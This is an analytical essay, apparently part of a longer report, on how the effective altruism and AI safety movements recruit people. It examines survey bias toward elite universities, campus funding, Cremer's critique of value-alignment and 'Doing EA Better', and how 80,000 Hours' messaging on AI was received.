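The groups had very unequal chances to influence respondents. Those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard had existed for much longer than some others at top universities, which began in 2016 or later, and most of the influences respondents described probably dated from 2015 to 2018. Older groups also had older members, who tended to get higher weights because they had had more time to impress people. This may partly explain why the four universities' share rose from 44% to 53% after weighting. A fair number of respondents had founded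 or run the groups they credited.

An organiser who takes an interest in a student can make a large difference. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, credits Harvard's AI safety group with spotting Wu's promise as a freshman and making sure Wu applied for things. An equally able student at a university with no such group would have had nobody to do this.

But outreach is probably not the only cause. About 7% of respondents had been undergraduates at MIT and 8% at each of Oxford and Cambridge. MIT has well under half as many undergraduates as either, so it produced respondents at about twice the rate per student, even though it didn't have one of the four dominant groups. Perhaps technical students find the subject more appealing or are better at it. However, 7% of 217 respondents is only about 15 people, so this is weak evidence.

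### An invented example

Suppose 100,000 students would be equally good at AI safety research. Four famous universities have 10,000 of them, and all other universities have 90,000. A funder pays 50 campus organisers and places 40 at those four because it has contacts there. Each organiser reaches 50 of these students, and one in ten of those reached enters the field. Some years later, the funder asks its advisers to name promising people. They recognise 80% of the recruits from the famous universities, where they have friends, and 40% of the others.

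| | Four famous universities | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Equally able students | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Organisers | 40 | 10 |
| Students reached | 2,000 | 500 |
| Recruits | 200 | 50 |
| Recruits whom advisers name | 160 | 20 |
| Share of the survey | 89% | 11% |

Students from the famous universities make up 10% of the talent pool but 89% of the people in the survey. Yet no student is better than any other, and an organiser produces five recruits at any university the funder sends them to.

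Now suppose the funder takes the survey as a guide. It doubles the number of organisers to 100 and places 89 at the famous universities and 11 elsewhere. Those at the famous universities bring in 445 recruits, of whom the advisers recognise 356. The others bring in 55, of whom the advisers recognise 22. In the next survey, the famous universities account for 94% of the recognised recruits. The funder would think its strategy was working better than ever, and would see nothing in the survey to suggest otherwise.

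Students differ in ability, and admission to Stanford is some evidence of ability. But the same pattern would appear whether elite students were better, the same or slightly worse, so we can't tell from it which is true. The funder could find out fairly cheaply by recording how many students each group reached and what it cost, then placing a few well-paid organisers at ordinary universities for comparison.

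### What the money bought on campus

Rose tentatively suggested that the uneven results left room for much more impact at elite universities "like Princeton and MIT". By July 2023, AI safety groups had sprung up within 18 months on about 20 campuses, including Harvard, MIT, Columbia, New York University and Georgia Tech, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. Many of their leaders had money from Open Philanthropy's new university fellowship. Rose had said that the published results announced no change in grant policy, so this sequence doesn't prove that the survey influenced the spending. But the survey was meant to inform such grants, so it probably played some part.

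The sums were smaller than the headlines suggested. The newspaper reported that student leaders could get up to $80,000 a year in fellowship pay, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses. The Open Philanthropy employee who replied on the movement's forum said that only someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city might get the full pay. Student groups and courses had received less than $25 million over eight years, under 5% of the nearly half a billion dollars in question. The newspaper listed scholarships among the things the money paid for but gave no separate figure for them.

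The employee also shared one American organiser's budget of about $7,500 as typical. It included $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for software and $3,000 for a retreat. By contrast, Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million, about 200 times as much, to two Stanford academics, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards, to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which pays for student research, holds a yearly conference and sponsors a student group.

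In 2022 a Stanford student, Gabriel Mukobi, founded an AI safety group there and published a plan to recruit widely and then "funnel" the most promising students onward. He planned to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Mukobi advertised the group's course by email with free bubble tea, and about 100 students had completed it by mid-2023. Edwards, who thought an AI takeover very unlikely, complained that the movement's online forums let students skip vetting by academic experts, but also came to think that the university should make room for the subject.

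Spending on recruitment has grown a great deal since the survey. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its largest grantees included several training programmes, 80,000 Hours and "a bunch of university groups". Bergal doesn't say how much the university groups received.

### How the survey can feed itself

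Critics fear that a survey like this is circular, with the funder paying for an organisation, asking people close to it what influenced them, and giving it more money when they name it.

Much of this happened with 80,000 Hours. Its leaders were among those who commented on the 2020 questionnaire. Open Philanthropy, which ran the survey and is by far the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, let it use the survey to help measure its own impact, but left those extra answers out of the published results. Those results placed 80,000 Hours in the top tier of influences. Its donation page now says the survey named it as one of seven organisations and individuals that seemed "most impactful on our respondents robustly, across multiple metrics".

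The funder repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, and Bergal published some of the results in March 2026. Asked to name the four most important influences on their careers, 25% listed a university group and 20% listed 80,000 Hours. 60% listed a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal warned that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the capacity-building organisations themselves, and that respondents may have thought of the funder's grantees because the funder was asking. The answers also mostly concerned 2020 to 2022.

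80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career review, uses this survey to recommend work that brings people into AI safety. It cites the finding that over 60% of several hundred people in the field credited a specific project of this kind, but it doesn't repeat Bergal's warnings. It also quotes Bergal on the value of such work and acknowledges Bergal's comments on a draft. A reader who takes the advice may well join a group that Coefficient Giving funds, and could then be counted as another success in the next survey.

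None of this requires bad faith. Funders ought to check what their grants achieve, and a charity will quote a good result. Rose treated the survey as one kind of evidence among many, and Bergal says the team tries to correct for the skew. The open EA Survey of 2024 offers some outside support, since 80,000 Hours came top there too, although its respondents are also mostly people who stayed. There is good evidence that 80,000 Hours and student groups influenced the people who stayed, but no check on whether other people, reached in other places, would have done as well, and running the same survey again won't provide one.

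### Recruiting beyond the famous campuses

Some of the movement's own leaders no longer treat elite students as the best audience. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, held around an invitation-only meeting, respondents compared other kinds of outreach with outreach to the top 20 universities. Their median estimates were that reaching very rich people was worth 7.5 times as much, sympathetic media 5.5 times and current policy-makers 5 times. The meeting was partly about communications and fundraising, which may have pushed these numbers up. Rich people and policy-makers are also hardly less privileged than elite students.

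Video is 80,000 Hours' biggest step toward a mass audience. In July 2025 it launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context. By its own count, the channel's first long film, about a forecast of rapid AI progress, got over three million views in a month. Its site now also offers an AI career adviser, "available to anyone" without an application. A film can reach a student at any university, but 80,000 Hours has so far published how many people watch, not who changes career as a result. It has suggested that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its others.

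BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, may be best placed to test this properly. According to 80,000 Hours, it has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in the field. Because it knows who took the courses as well as who got jobs, it could compare students from famous and ordinary universities who took the same courses. The comparison would be imperfect, since employers may prefer famous degrees too, but it would include people who didn't get jobs in the field, whom the funder's surveys leave out.

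Effective altruism groups remain active at famous universities. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), published in 34th Street Magazine in April, described the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, an Ivy League university. Bergal's article includes career stories from nine people in AI safety, five of whom passed through student circles at Harvard, Oxford or Cambridge. Bergal openly chose the stories to make a point, so they aren't a representative sample. The 2023 survey would be better evidence, but its published results combine all university groups, so readers can't tell whether the four that dominated in 2020 still do.

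## Carla Zoe Cremer's objections to value-alignment, and "Doing EA Better"

Carla Zoe Cremer thinks that effective altruists mostly agree with one another because they choose one another for agreement. She was once an enthusiast. In 2017 the German magazine *Stern* profiled her as a 22-year-old who had sold fair-trade coffee for charity before turning to ways of helping that she thought more effective, according to *The good delusion* (2022), a later article about the movement. In 2020 she published an essay on the movement's online forum objecting to value-alignment, the practice of testing colleagues for agreement with the movement's outlook.

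### Why agreement is efficient, and what it costs

Cremer granted that like-minded colleagues get more done. Effective altruists want to do the most good with their money and time, and a team that already agrees on aims and methods can skip most of the arguing. She asked readers to imagine repeatedly debating the value of the scientific method with other members. Sharing jargon, software and even eating habits saves a little more time.

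The harm from recruiting like-minded people appears later. Every group has some assumptions that its members have examined and agreed on, some that they accept without examination though they know there are alternatives, and some that they don't realise they are making. Cremer suggested that many effective altruists take for granted both technological fixes and the idea that change comes through elites. To find out that such an assumption is wrong, a group needs a member who finds the alternative plausible enough to insist on an investigation, and colleagues who take that member seriously. Each like-minded recruit makes this a little less likely.

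A business with this problem eventually loses money. The part of the movement that tries to improve the distant future gets no such signal, so disagreement among colleagues is one of the few ways left to correct its mistakes. Cremer wrote in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) that someone who is wrong about how today's work will affect people in 300 years will never know, and neither will the donors.

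Cremer also complained that nobody had defined value-alignment. In the movement's public writing, "value-aligned" could mean supporting the movement, sharing a worldview or working on the most important problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism had warned that less aligned newcomers could "dilute" the movement, without saying what newcomers had to agree with. She had the impression that people counted as aligned once they had adopted enough of the usual beliefs and habits. In her view, small disagreements were welcome and made everybody feel open-minded, but someone who disagreed about fundamentals looked like a bad fit.

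Cremer argues that hierarchy and esteem for intelligence make this worse. A few institutions, among them Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, hand out the money, jobs and reputation. Their leaders move between them and hire and fund people who think as they do. Members admire these leaders for their intellect and defer to them, which feels like modesty. Someone puzzled by a leader's decision may have spotted a mistake or misunderstood the decision, and speaking up risks looking slow. Fundamental criticism therefore rarely reaches the leaders, who take the quiet as a sign that they are right. People who feel out of place leave or never join, so the next round of selection starts from a narrower group.

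Cremer's best hard evidence was about moral philosophy. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists leaned toward consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. Only 3% leaned toward deontology, which holds that some duties bind us whatever the results, compared with 25% of philosophers. But a movement devoted to doing the most good will attract people who already judge acts by their results, so these figures can't show how much of the gap, if any, is due to groupthink.

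The rest came mostly from her own experience between 2015 and 2020. She said she didn't know how often the pattern occurred, and that it could arise without bad intentions. One reader thought her examples of hero worship, such as a fan telling MacAskill how much they looked forward to his book, were normal politeness. Another thought the movement had become better at correcting itself over the years. Cremer asked only for a definition of value-alignment and some research into how much of it was useful.

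### The orthodoxy and "Sam"

In January 2023 about ten anonymous effective altruists posted *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. It repeated many of Cremer's complaints, and they had written most of it before FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed.

The group offered the definition that Cremer had found missing. In practice, they wrote, value-alignment measures how far somebody accepts an "orthodoxy" that the movement's main institutions share and promote. The package includes:

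- longtermism and utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that tries to maximise total wellbeing;
- the habit of attaching personal probabilities to beliefs and revising them as evidence arrives;
- trust in philanthropy led by experts, and a view of history as a story of progress;
- the practice of ranking problems by their size, tractability and neglectedness;
- an approach to existential risk that takes the dangers one at a time and looks mainly for technical solutions.

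Hardly any of this follows from wanting to do the most good. A doctor could care deeply about helping others and reject every item. If the group is right, a recruiter who thinks they are checking for altruism may be checking for a set of opinions.

"Doing EA Better" also describes the average member, whom it names Sam. He is a white man in his twenties or thirties from an upper-middle-class family in a rich Western country, a utilitarian and a political centrist, who studied something like philosophy or computer science at an elite university. He reads a narrow range of blogs and drinks Huel, a powdered meal. It argues that the 80,000 Hours website "seems purpose-written for Sam" and gives little attention to people from the humanities or without a degree.

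The movement's own surveys match Sam, the "average" effective altruist in "Doing EA Better", on age, and most respondents share his sex and race. But respondents lean clearly to the left, unlike Sam, and only a minority studied at one of the world's top 25 universities. Sam looks more like the people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. That fits the caveat in "Doing EA Better" that its criticisms applied mainly to certain influential parts of the movement, though it makes Sam a poor "average".

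The most useful distinction in "Doing EA Better" is between shallow and deep criticism. A shallow critic might say, in the movement's own vocabulary, that a programme deserves a rating 12% higher, while a deep critic says that the rating method or a leader is wrong, and may sound like an outsider. "Doing EA Better" argues that the movement is excellent at hearing shallow criticism and very poor at hearing deep criticism. Its example is an entry to the movement's 2022 criticism contest that warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career, and won nothing.

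A researcher within the movement replied that this hadn't been their experience. They had co-written a deep criticism, arguing that most of the movement's money had gone to highly suboptimal causes, and people had rewarded them for it. They asked for examples of critics who had suffered. The group answered that there are few examples because fear stops people from publishing criticism. That may be true, but it also means that a lack of examples can never count against the claim. *Doing EA Better* received 261 points on the forum, a high score, so many members evidently wanted to read deep criticism, even if its writers didn't dare to sign it.

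### Do varied groups think better?

"Doing EA Better" bases much of its case on research into collective intelligence, the study of how well groups solve problems. It concludes from this research that groups do better when they are diverse "along essentially all dimensions", when everyone feels able to speak, and when members have good social skills.

The best-known experiment in that field supports the later items on this list better than the first. In 2010 a team led by the psychologist Anita Woolley put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group various tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The members' average intelligence predicted a group's performance only weakly. How well members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes and how evenly they shared the talking were better predictors. Groups with more women also did better, but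 largely because women scored higher on reading emotions. This suggests that social skill helps a group, but it doesn't show that a mixture of people does.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta dispute even that. They ran three similar studies and reported in 2017 that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no evidence that more women or more even turn-taking improved the results. In 2021 Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 participants and again found that the way members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Neither side claims that demographic variety by itself makes a group more intelligent.

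Studies of real workplaces are more relevant. In 2011 Suzanne Bell and colleagues combined the results of many studies of teams. Teams whose members had different professional specialities performed slightly better, and those with a mix of educational backgrounds tended to be more creative. Teams that were more mixed by race or sex performed slightly worse. These correlations were all small, and teams differ in many other ways, so they don't show that hiring women harms a team. But the results fit the group's call for more disciplines much better than its call for diversity along all dimensions.

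The effect of varied opinions is easier to determine, because part of it is arithmetic. When a group averages its members' estimates of a number, the squared error of that average always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three advisers estimate how many of 100 advisees will change jobs, and the true answer is 40.

| Team | Guesses | Average | Group's error |
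|---|---|---|---|
| Three who think alike | 50, 52, 54 | 52 | 12 |
| One replaced by an equally accurate dissenter | 30, 52, 54 | 45.3 | 5.3 |
| One replaced by a wildly inaccurate dissenter | 90, 52, 54 | 65.3 | 25.3 |

In the second team, the newcomer's guess is 10 off, like that of the person they replaced, but in the opposite direction, so the group's error falls by more than half. The third team also has far more variety than the first but does much worse, because the newcomer's guess is far off in the same direction as everyone else's. Dissent helps a group when the dissenters are reasonably accurate and make different mistakes from the rest of the group.

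The formula does not include race, sex or class, so background matters only as far as it leads people to know or notice different things. It probably does for some questions, such as what puts poorer graduates off a career site, and hardly at all for others. One person whom 80,000 Hours interviewed anonymously about diversity thought that variety of opinion and variety of race and sex were both important but "at best weakly correlated".

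Deference, however, directly undermines the benefit. If two of the three advisers copy the third, their answers have zero variance and the group is exactly as wrong as that one person. The same happens if all three are brilliant but defer to the same essay.

### The paper that some colleagues tried to stop

In 2021 Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote a paper criticising their own field. They argued that its dominant school, which they called the techno-utopian approach, builds values into what looks like neutral analysis. That school judges catastrophes largely by the loss of a vast, technologically advanced future, which many people may not want. They wrote that people reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, so a fair and more democratic process should decide. They also wanted the field to be more varied and to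 consider more closely how other disciplines assess complex risks.

The paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp expected to be sceptical. In *Democratising Risk*, the forum post announcing the paper, Cremer (2021) wrote that they had "lost sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over it. Some reviewers told them that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Several of them were senior scholars who said in private that criticising the movement's central figures could lose institutions their grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. *Doing EA Better* adds that the dispute caused conflict at Kemp's centre for much of 2021.

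Funders replied quickly and kindly. MacAskill apologised for what the two had been through and offered to find money for in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. A grant-maker wrote that the paper would not count as a "black mark" in any decision they made. Another commenter said whoever had warned of angry funders hadn't spoken for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, which pools donors' money for grants, said it would also like to pay for critiques.

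Others thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. The most prominent critic in the comments, who used the name Rubi, found it poorly argued and far too broad. Rubi said it questioned the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones without presenting the case for that policy, and recommended democracy without discussing how to represent people who aren't born yet. Rubi also asked what "tried to prevent" meant and whether the threat to funding was real or imagined. The two authors answered that they had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, and that nobody asks the field's favourite texts to rebut every objection. But the two omissions Rubi named were fairly obvious, and a stronger paper would have dealt with them.

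Whether the paper was good doesn't settle whether the pressure was proper. Reviewers can tell authors that a draft is bad, but according to Cremer these ones raised money. She and Kemp said they didn't know if the fears were justified, so the episode is evidence that people were afraid and acted on it. It is not evidence that any funder punished anyone. (In her article for Vox, Cremer quoted an unnamed member who claimed to have lost funding as a "troublemaker", which nobody outside can check.)

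The funders' promises don't quite solve the problem either. Colleagues worried about their institutions' budgets pressured Cremer and Kemp, and a grant-maker in San Francisco can't easily stop a nervous academic in England from guessing how the grant-maker feels. A wrong guess could close an institute when one funder dominates, so academics would have less reason to guess anxiously if there were ten. Several commenters agreed that more funders would help. One pointed out that funders would still have to tell bad work from work they merely disagree with, and that if they differed too much, they might fund work that other funders thought harmful.

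Cremer took further proposals to MacAskill in early 2022, including rewards for disagreeing with leaders, reports on conflicts of interest, protection for whistleblowers and democratic control of some grants. She says none of them came to anything. A forum critic pointed out that democratic control would be difficult in practice because, with billions of dollars at stake, a great many people would suddenly want to count as effective altruists, and the movement would have no democratic way to refuse them. The other measures don't have this problem, and most of them would cost little.

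### What counts as promising

Cremer wrote mainly about colleagues, but her argument also applies to career advisers. Advisers decide whom to talk to, whom to introduce to employers and whom to describe as promising. If they slightly prefer people who share the movement's outlook in any of these decisions, they can change who enters the field without telling anyone what to think.

Preferences for like-minded applicants compound across steps, so a preference that wouldn't look scandalous at any single step can have a large total effect. Suppose 200 equally able people apply, and half of them share the adviser's outlook. At each of three steps (getting a call, an introduction and a job), 60% of those who share it go through, compared with 40% of those who don't. About 22 of the first group and 6 of the second get jobs, so people who share the outlook make up half of the applicants but 77% of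 the recruits.

Cremer described one attempt to turn such preferences into numbers, a draft from the Centre for Effective Altruism that was leaked to her in 2019. It scored people on "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. According to Vox, staff were to score attendees at the movement's conferences and share a list of likely recruits with 80,000 Hours. The qualities scored included integrity, conscientiousness, IQ and "being value-aligned". People earned points for IQ only above 120, and lost points for an IQ of 100. Those who worked on global poverty or climate change scored low, and those who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations scored highest. Thirteen points were worth 3 million "aligned dollars".

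Its creator told Cremer that the centre had dropped the measure, and she acknowledged that it was a draft. One table was titled "crappy uncalibrated talent table". When Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk*, shared the article on the forum, a commenter said that most charities keep databases like this, and that Greenpeace, for example, might record that a teenager who signed a petition has little money now but may give later. Another doubted that such databases usually estimate IQ, and a third called measuring IQ a stupid idea that would at least require a real test.

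The comparison with a donor database is partly fair, because organisations have to decide whom to call back and a written score is easier to challenge than a hunch. But how much someone can give is a fact about them, whereas PELTIV gave people marks for agreeing on which problems matter. Nothing in Cremer's account shows that 80,000 Hours used such a list, but if it had, an excellent malaria researcher would have looked like a poor prospect.

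### How much agreement is useful

The best reply to Cremer is that people who want different things can't easily work together. The researcher who defended the movement's openness said that working in organisations that mixed effective altruists with others had been much harder. If one colleague thinks stopping AI progress would be good and another thinks it would be a disaster, they will struggle to write a strategy together. Commenters on Cremer and Kemp's paper drew a comparison with an animal-rights funder, which they argued can reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals.

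Critics accept some of this. The paper *we are incredibly homogenous*, a separately posted extract from *Doing EA Better*, grants that people need some shared beliefs to work together, though it sees no immediate danger of the movement becoming too diverse. Its proposed reforms include hiring more people with little or no past involvement in the movement, provided they care about doing the most good, and preferring subject experts to "value-aligned" candidates for the more senior research jobs. The disagreement is over what people have to share. An adviser who helps people reduce risks from AI should care whether AI causes a catastrophe, but needn't hold a particular view on how likely that is or whether a technical fix would work. Checking that candidates share the movement's goals protects cooperation, but also requiring them to share its beliefs about the world removes the people most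 likely to notice a mistake. Because the movement uses the vague term "value-alignment" for both, an interviewer can screen candidates for their beliefs and defend this as a test of their goals.

Some agreement may also reflect good arguments. In a response that commenters on the extract discussed, Ozy Brennan didn't think it a bad sign that a movement broadly agrees on many political questions, because some policies are harmful and others help. Similarly, doctors' agreement about vaccines isn't a reason to hire sceptics for balance. This is a fair point about questions on which evidence has accumulated, but it is much weaker for predictions about the next century, where the evidence is thin, and for people who agree by deferring to others. One person 80,000 Hours interviewed complained that everybody in the movement reads "the same four blogs" and that people who work out their own worldview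 get a reputation for craziness. If that is right, agreement among many people may reflect only a few independent judgements.

Hiring for background is a different policy from hiring for dissent, because a team with equal numbers of men and women from five continents could all have taken the same course on AI risk. The defender of the movement also remarked that people who demand diversity of every kind rarely ask for more Trump supporters or religious fundamentalists. The extract does call for both policies, including varied political beliefs, people of different classes and races, and hires with "heretical" views who can sincerely play devil's advocate.

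One interviewee gave a better argument for connecting the two, saying that people confuse "who's good" with "who's similar to me" without noticing. Sex and race are easy to see and count, so an organisation that forces itself to recruit beyond its usual type has to notice which of its standards measure talent and which measure only similarity. On this view, demographic targets are a crude way to find hidden bias, and may be worth having even if women and men on average hold identical opinions about AI. The argument, which the interviewee based on practical experience, is plausible, but it concerns fair hiring more than better forecasts.

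### 80,000 Hours' own team

In 2014 the full-time core team of 80,000 Hours was three white men. The organisation called this a problem in that year's review and took steps to fix it. It looked harder for candidates from underrepresented groups, tested people with trial work because interviews are more biased, shared salaries within the team and set them by formula, and let staff choose their hours. By the end of 2017 the core team was seven white men. About half of its nine or so freelancers were women, and two came from minority backgrounds.

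White men made up about 62% of the movement's survey respondents in 2019. Seven people drawn at random from such a group would all be white men about one time in 28. 80,000 Hours conceded that its team was even more unbalanced than its community. It had also warned that a narrow group tends to reproduce itself, which is Cremer's loop on a smaller scale, and made hiring at least one person from an underrepresented group a top priority for 2018, using up to 5–10% of its resources.

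To reach more women, 80,000 Hours gave priority to writing about fields where women held over 45% of the jobs, including nursing, allied health and executive search. When it narrowed its audience around 2018, its staff listed the articles on allied health and executive search among those that hadn't worked. They may have been right about the articles, but because 80,000 Hours recruits much of its staff from its readers, narrowing the readership makes it harder to diversify the team.

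The team did change, and women have since held senior posts, with Michelle Hutchinson in charge of advising and Arden Koehler in charge of the website. But 80,000 Hours still looked for a shared outlook when hiring. After two failed attempts to hire for its internal operations team, it decided in 2020 that it had put too much weight on experience in office management and should have looked for people who were "unusually capable and strongly aligned with our mission". It soon filled the post that way. This is the efficiency Cremer described, and it seems a sensible choice for a job that involves a lot of trust and little research. The same preference would be riskier in hiring the people who decide which problems readers should work on.

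Staff at 80,000 Hours share a mission but do not agree on everything else. In early 2023, the organisation reported that staff views had become more varied as it grew, so it needed a policy on what counted as its own view. Someone who had worked there in various roles since 2014 agreed with *Doing EA Better* that a poorly defined idea of value-alignment had major downsides, some of which they had experienced themselves. They had taken several years to accept utilitarianism, longtermism and AI safety. They mostly left in 2015 over strategy, messaging and fit with colleagues, then returned in 2017 for about four years. Even so, they had no better system to propose and thought that, on reflection, the existing one might be about right.

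## The message about AI that readers took from 80,000 Hours

Cremer worried about a movement that picks people who already agree. People can also come to agree after joining by adopting the opinions of an adviser they trust. The best-documented case is from early 2020, when staff at 80,000 Hours found that some of their keenest readers had come away with a much cruder view of AI than the staff held.

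EarlyVelcro (2019) had made the complaint on the movement's forum a few months earlier, writing in *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?* that the main advice article on the 80,000 Hours site had "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety". Benjamin Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, replied that only two of the article's nine priority paths were directly about AI safety. Another reader found this slightly disingenuous, because many of the other paths could help AI safety indirectly. Todd's colleague Howie Lempel conceded that AI could seem to dominate, since most of the other paths were about building capacity, and that 80,000 Hours had published a great deal about AI in the previous year.

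### What the poll found

Brenton Mayer, another member of staff, then informally polled several highly engaged members of the movement on how important they thought 80,000 Hours considered AI, compared with other ways of improving the long-run future, and asked the staff for their actual views. According to 80,000 Hours, the members thought it valued AI careers 2 to 5 times more highly, relative to those other priorities, than it did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the movement's labour to go to AI as it did.

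80,000 Hours gives the sample size only as "several," and Mayer did not choose people at random, so the exact multiples mean little. But these people had followed the movement closely, so careless skimming probably doesn't explain the result. Staff also listed it among their mistakes and said that they had given the wrong impression from about 2017 to 2019.

The poll measured what readers thought their advisers believed, not what they believed themselves. EarlyVelcro took the strongest possible message from the article and rejected it. In a later edition of *EA Survey*, the movement's open survey, respondents on average wanted 23.2% of resources to go to AI risks. They allocated less to AI and other existential risks than the movement's leaders had at a 2019 meeting, and more to global health and farm animals. 80,000 Hours has said that its views were reasonably close to the average at that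 meeting. So ordinary members probably wanted less for AI than 80,000 Hours did, which suggests they did not defer to it completely.

### Correcting it without overcorrecting

80,000 Hours took several steps, some of which it was already considering before the poll. It released a podcast interview with Ben Garfinkel, who had scrutinised the classic arguments for AI risk, and published longer lists of problems and careers worth exploring. Its research director, Robert Wiblin, argued in the post *Consider a wider range of jobs, paths and problems* (2020) that many people who want to improve the long-run future focus too much on a handful of organisations. He wrote that it would be "both crazy and impossible" to cram thousands of people into them any time soon.

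The staff decided against the most obvious fix, a post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI. They had once published something similar about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, and readers had taken a far stronger message from it than the staff intended. AI safety was still their top priority, so they feared that a second overreaction would do a lot of harm.

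*Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a post on the movement's forum, explains why such corrections go wrong. Some readers had believed that effective altruism was all about earning to give, and hearing repeatedly that it wasn't would help them. But the same message probably gave some readers who had never believed this the opposite misconception.

By July 2022 the staff thought their recent articles had, if anything, understated how much they prioritized AI. They cited no second poll, so this is only their impression, but it suggests that an adviser with millions of readers can't easily tell which way its audience is currently mistaken.

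### How a ranking turns into an instruction

The 80,000 Hours ranking of problems doesn't by itself determine what any particular reader should do. In *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, 80,000 Hours warns that somebody may have 100 times the impact in a job that suits them better, which can easily outweigh a problem's place on the list. It also points out that if everyone followed its advice, the list would have to be totally different, because the top problems would no longer be neglected.

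These qualifications are harder to remember than the order of the list. Todd worried about this in a 2020 podcast, *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues). He imagined someone who stretches to become a slightly above-average economist because 80,000 Hours recommends economics, but who would have been amazing at psychology. 80,000 Hours has also described an actual case, a magician who had a realistic chance of a national television show but was considering a job in consulting, partly because of its articles on the subject. Its staff thought magic was the better choice.

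The list loses more detail when other people pass it on. Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) kept the remark that there are many reasonable ways to disagree, but described the problems as "emerging world crises" and the background on each as "updated daily". 80,000 Hours had stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AI, and said its views on them were unlikely to stay current.

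The most important retelling of 80,000 Hours' message probably happens among friends. Richard Ngo, who worked in AI safety, described the process in *The career and the community* (2019). He had noticed a pattern in which critics accused 80,000 Hours of misleading people, and 80,000 Hours pointed to articles where it had said the right thing all along. He had no strong opinion on who was right, because he thought people also respond to implicit recommendations.

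Ngo's example was jobs at the movement's own organisations. The people who hand out money and advice tend to work at these organisations or know those who do. They believe in the work and don't want to criticise their friends. Newcomers admire them and want to stay in the same circle, so these jobs come to look like the natural choice. Each organisation also wants as many applicants as possible. A student who sees many applicants assumes they can't all be wrong, though most of them may be reasoning in the same way, which economists call an information cascade. Having many applicants also makes the jobs harder to get and therefore more prestigious, which attracts still more.

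Ngo concluded that saying only true things isn't enough to avoid misleading people, and that the movement should actively compensate for the social pull. He didn't think 80,000 Hours deserved most of the blame, since a dedicated member who had spent hundreds of hours on these questions was unlikely to be misled by a few articles. He had once been convinced that getting into AI safety would be easy, but he couldn't recall reading this in any 80,000 Hours article and thought he had mostly picked it up from other students.

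Ngo admitted that many of his claims were unsubstantiated, and one person's memory of where a belief came from is weak evidence. But MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, described something similar in a forum comment. He wrote that he had felt something like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would hold very different views if he had been in a different social environment.

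### How far one adviser reaches

In 2014, about 20% of respondents to the movement's survey said that 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, and by 2024 the share was 59%. 80,000 Hours also reports that 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections, at 42%. About a quarter of the newest members first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours.

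The survey exaggerates this a little, because nearly a fifth of respondents found it through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the 59% falls to 53%, still more than any other influence. Respondents could also name several influences, so the 34% doesn't mean a third of the movement owes its career to 80,000 Hours.

However, the figures leave out people whom 80,000 Hours reached indirectly. Among the most engaged members, 61% credited personal connections with helping them do good, but many of those connections had presumably read the 80,000 Hours website. A student who hears from an article, a podcast and three friends that AI is the top problem may not realize that all of them got the idea from 80,000 Hours.

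### Whose views the 2025 list follows

The 2025 shift to artificial general intelligence also changed the message to readers. Under the announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach*, a staff member wrote that the website didn't fully reflect how urgent they thought rapid progress in AI was. The announcement also said that 80,000 Hours still didn't think everyone trying to do the most good should work on AI. The readers in Mayer's poll had been wrong about what the staff believed in 2020, but they had roughly anticipated the organisation's later direction. That doesn't show they had reasoned better, since AI improved greatly in between.

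80,000 Hours revised its list of problems a few months later. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it added the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, ranking this near the top. It also replaced its separate categories with a single ranking. The old system, introduced in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), had factory farming among the top problems and "emerging challenges" in a separate category. These challenges, such as the moral status of digital minds, now rank above factory farming, although 80,000 Hours calls them more speculative.

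In its review of the period, 80,000 Hours says it updated the order "in line with current views of researchers in the global catastrophic risk community", meaning people who study disasters that could threaten humanity. These are the right people to ask on some questions. For example, someone who has spent years on biological weapons knows far more than a career adviser about whether an engineered pandemic is a bigger danger than a war between great powers.

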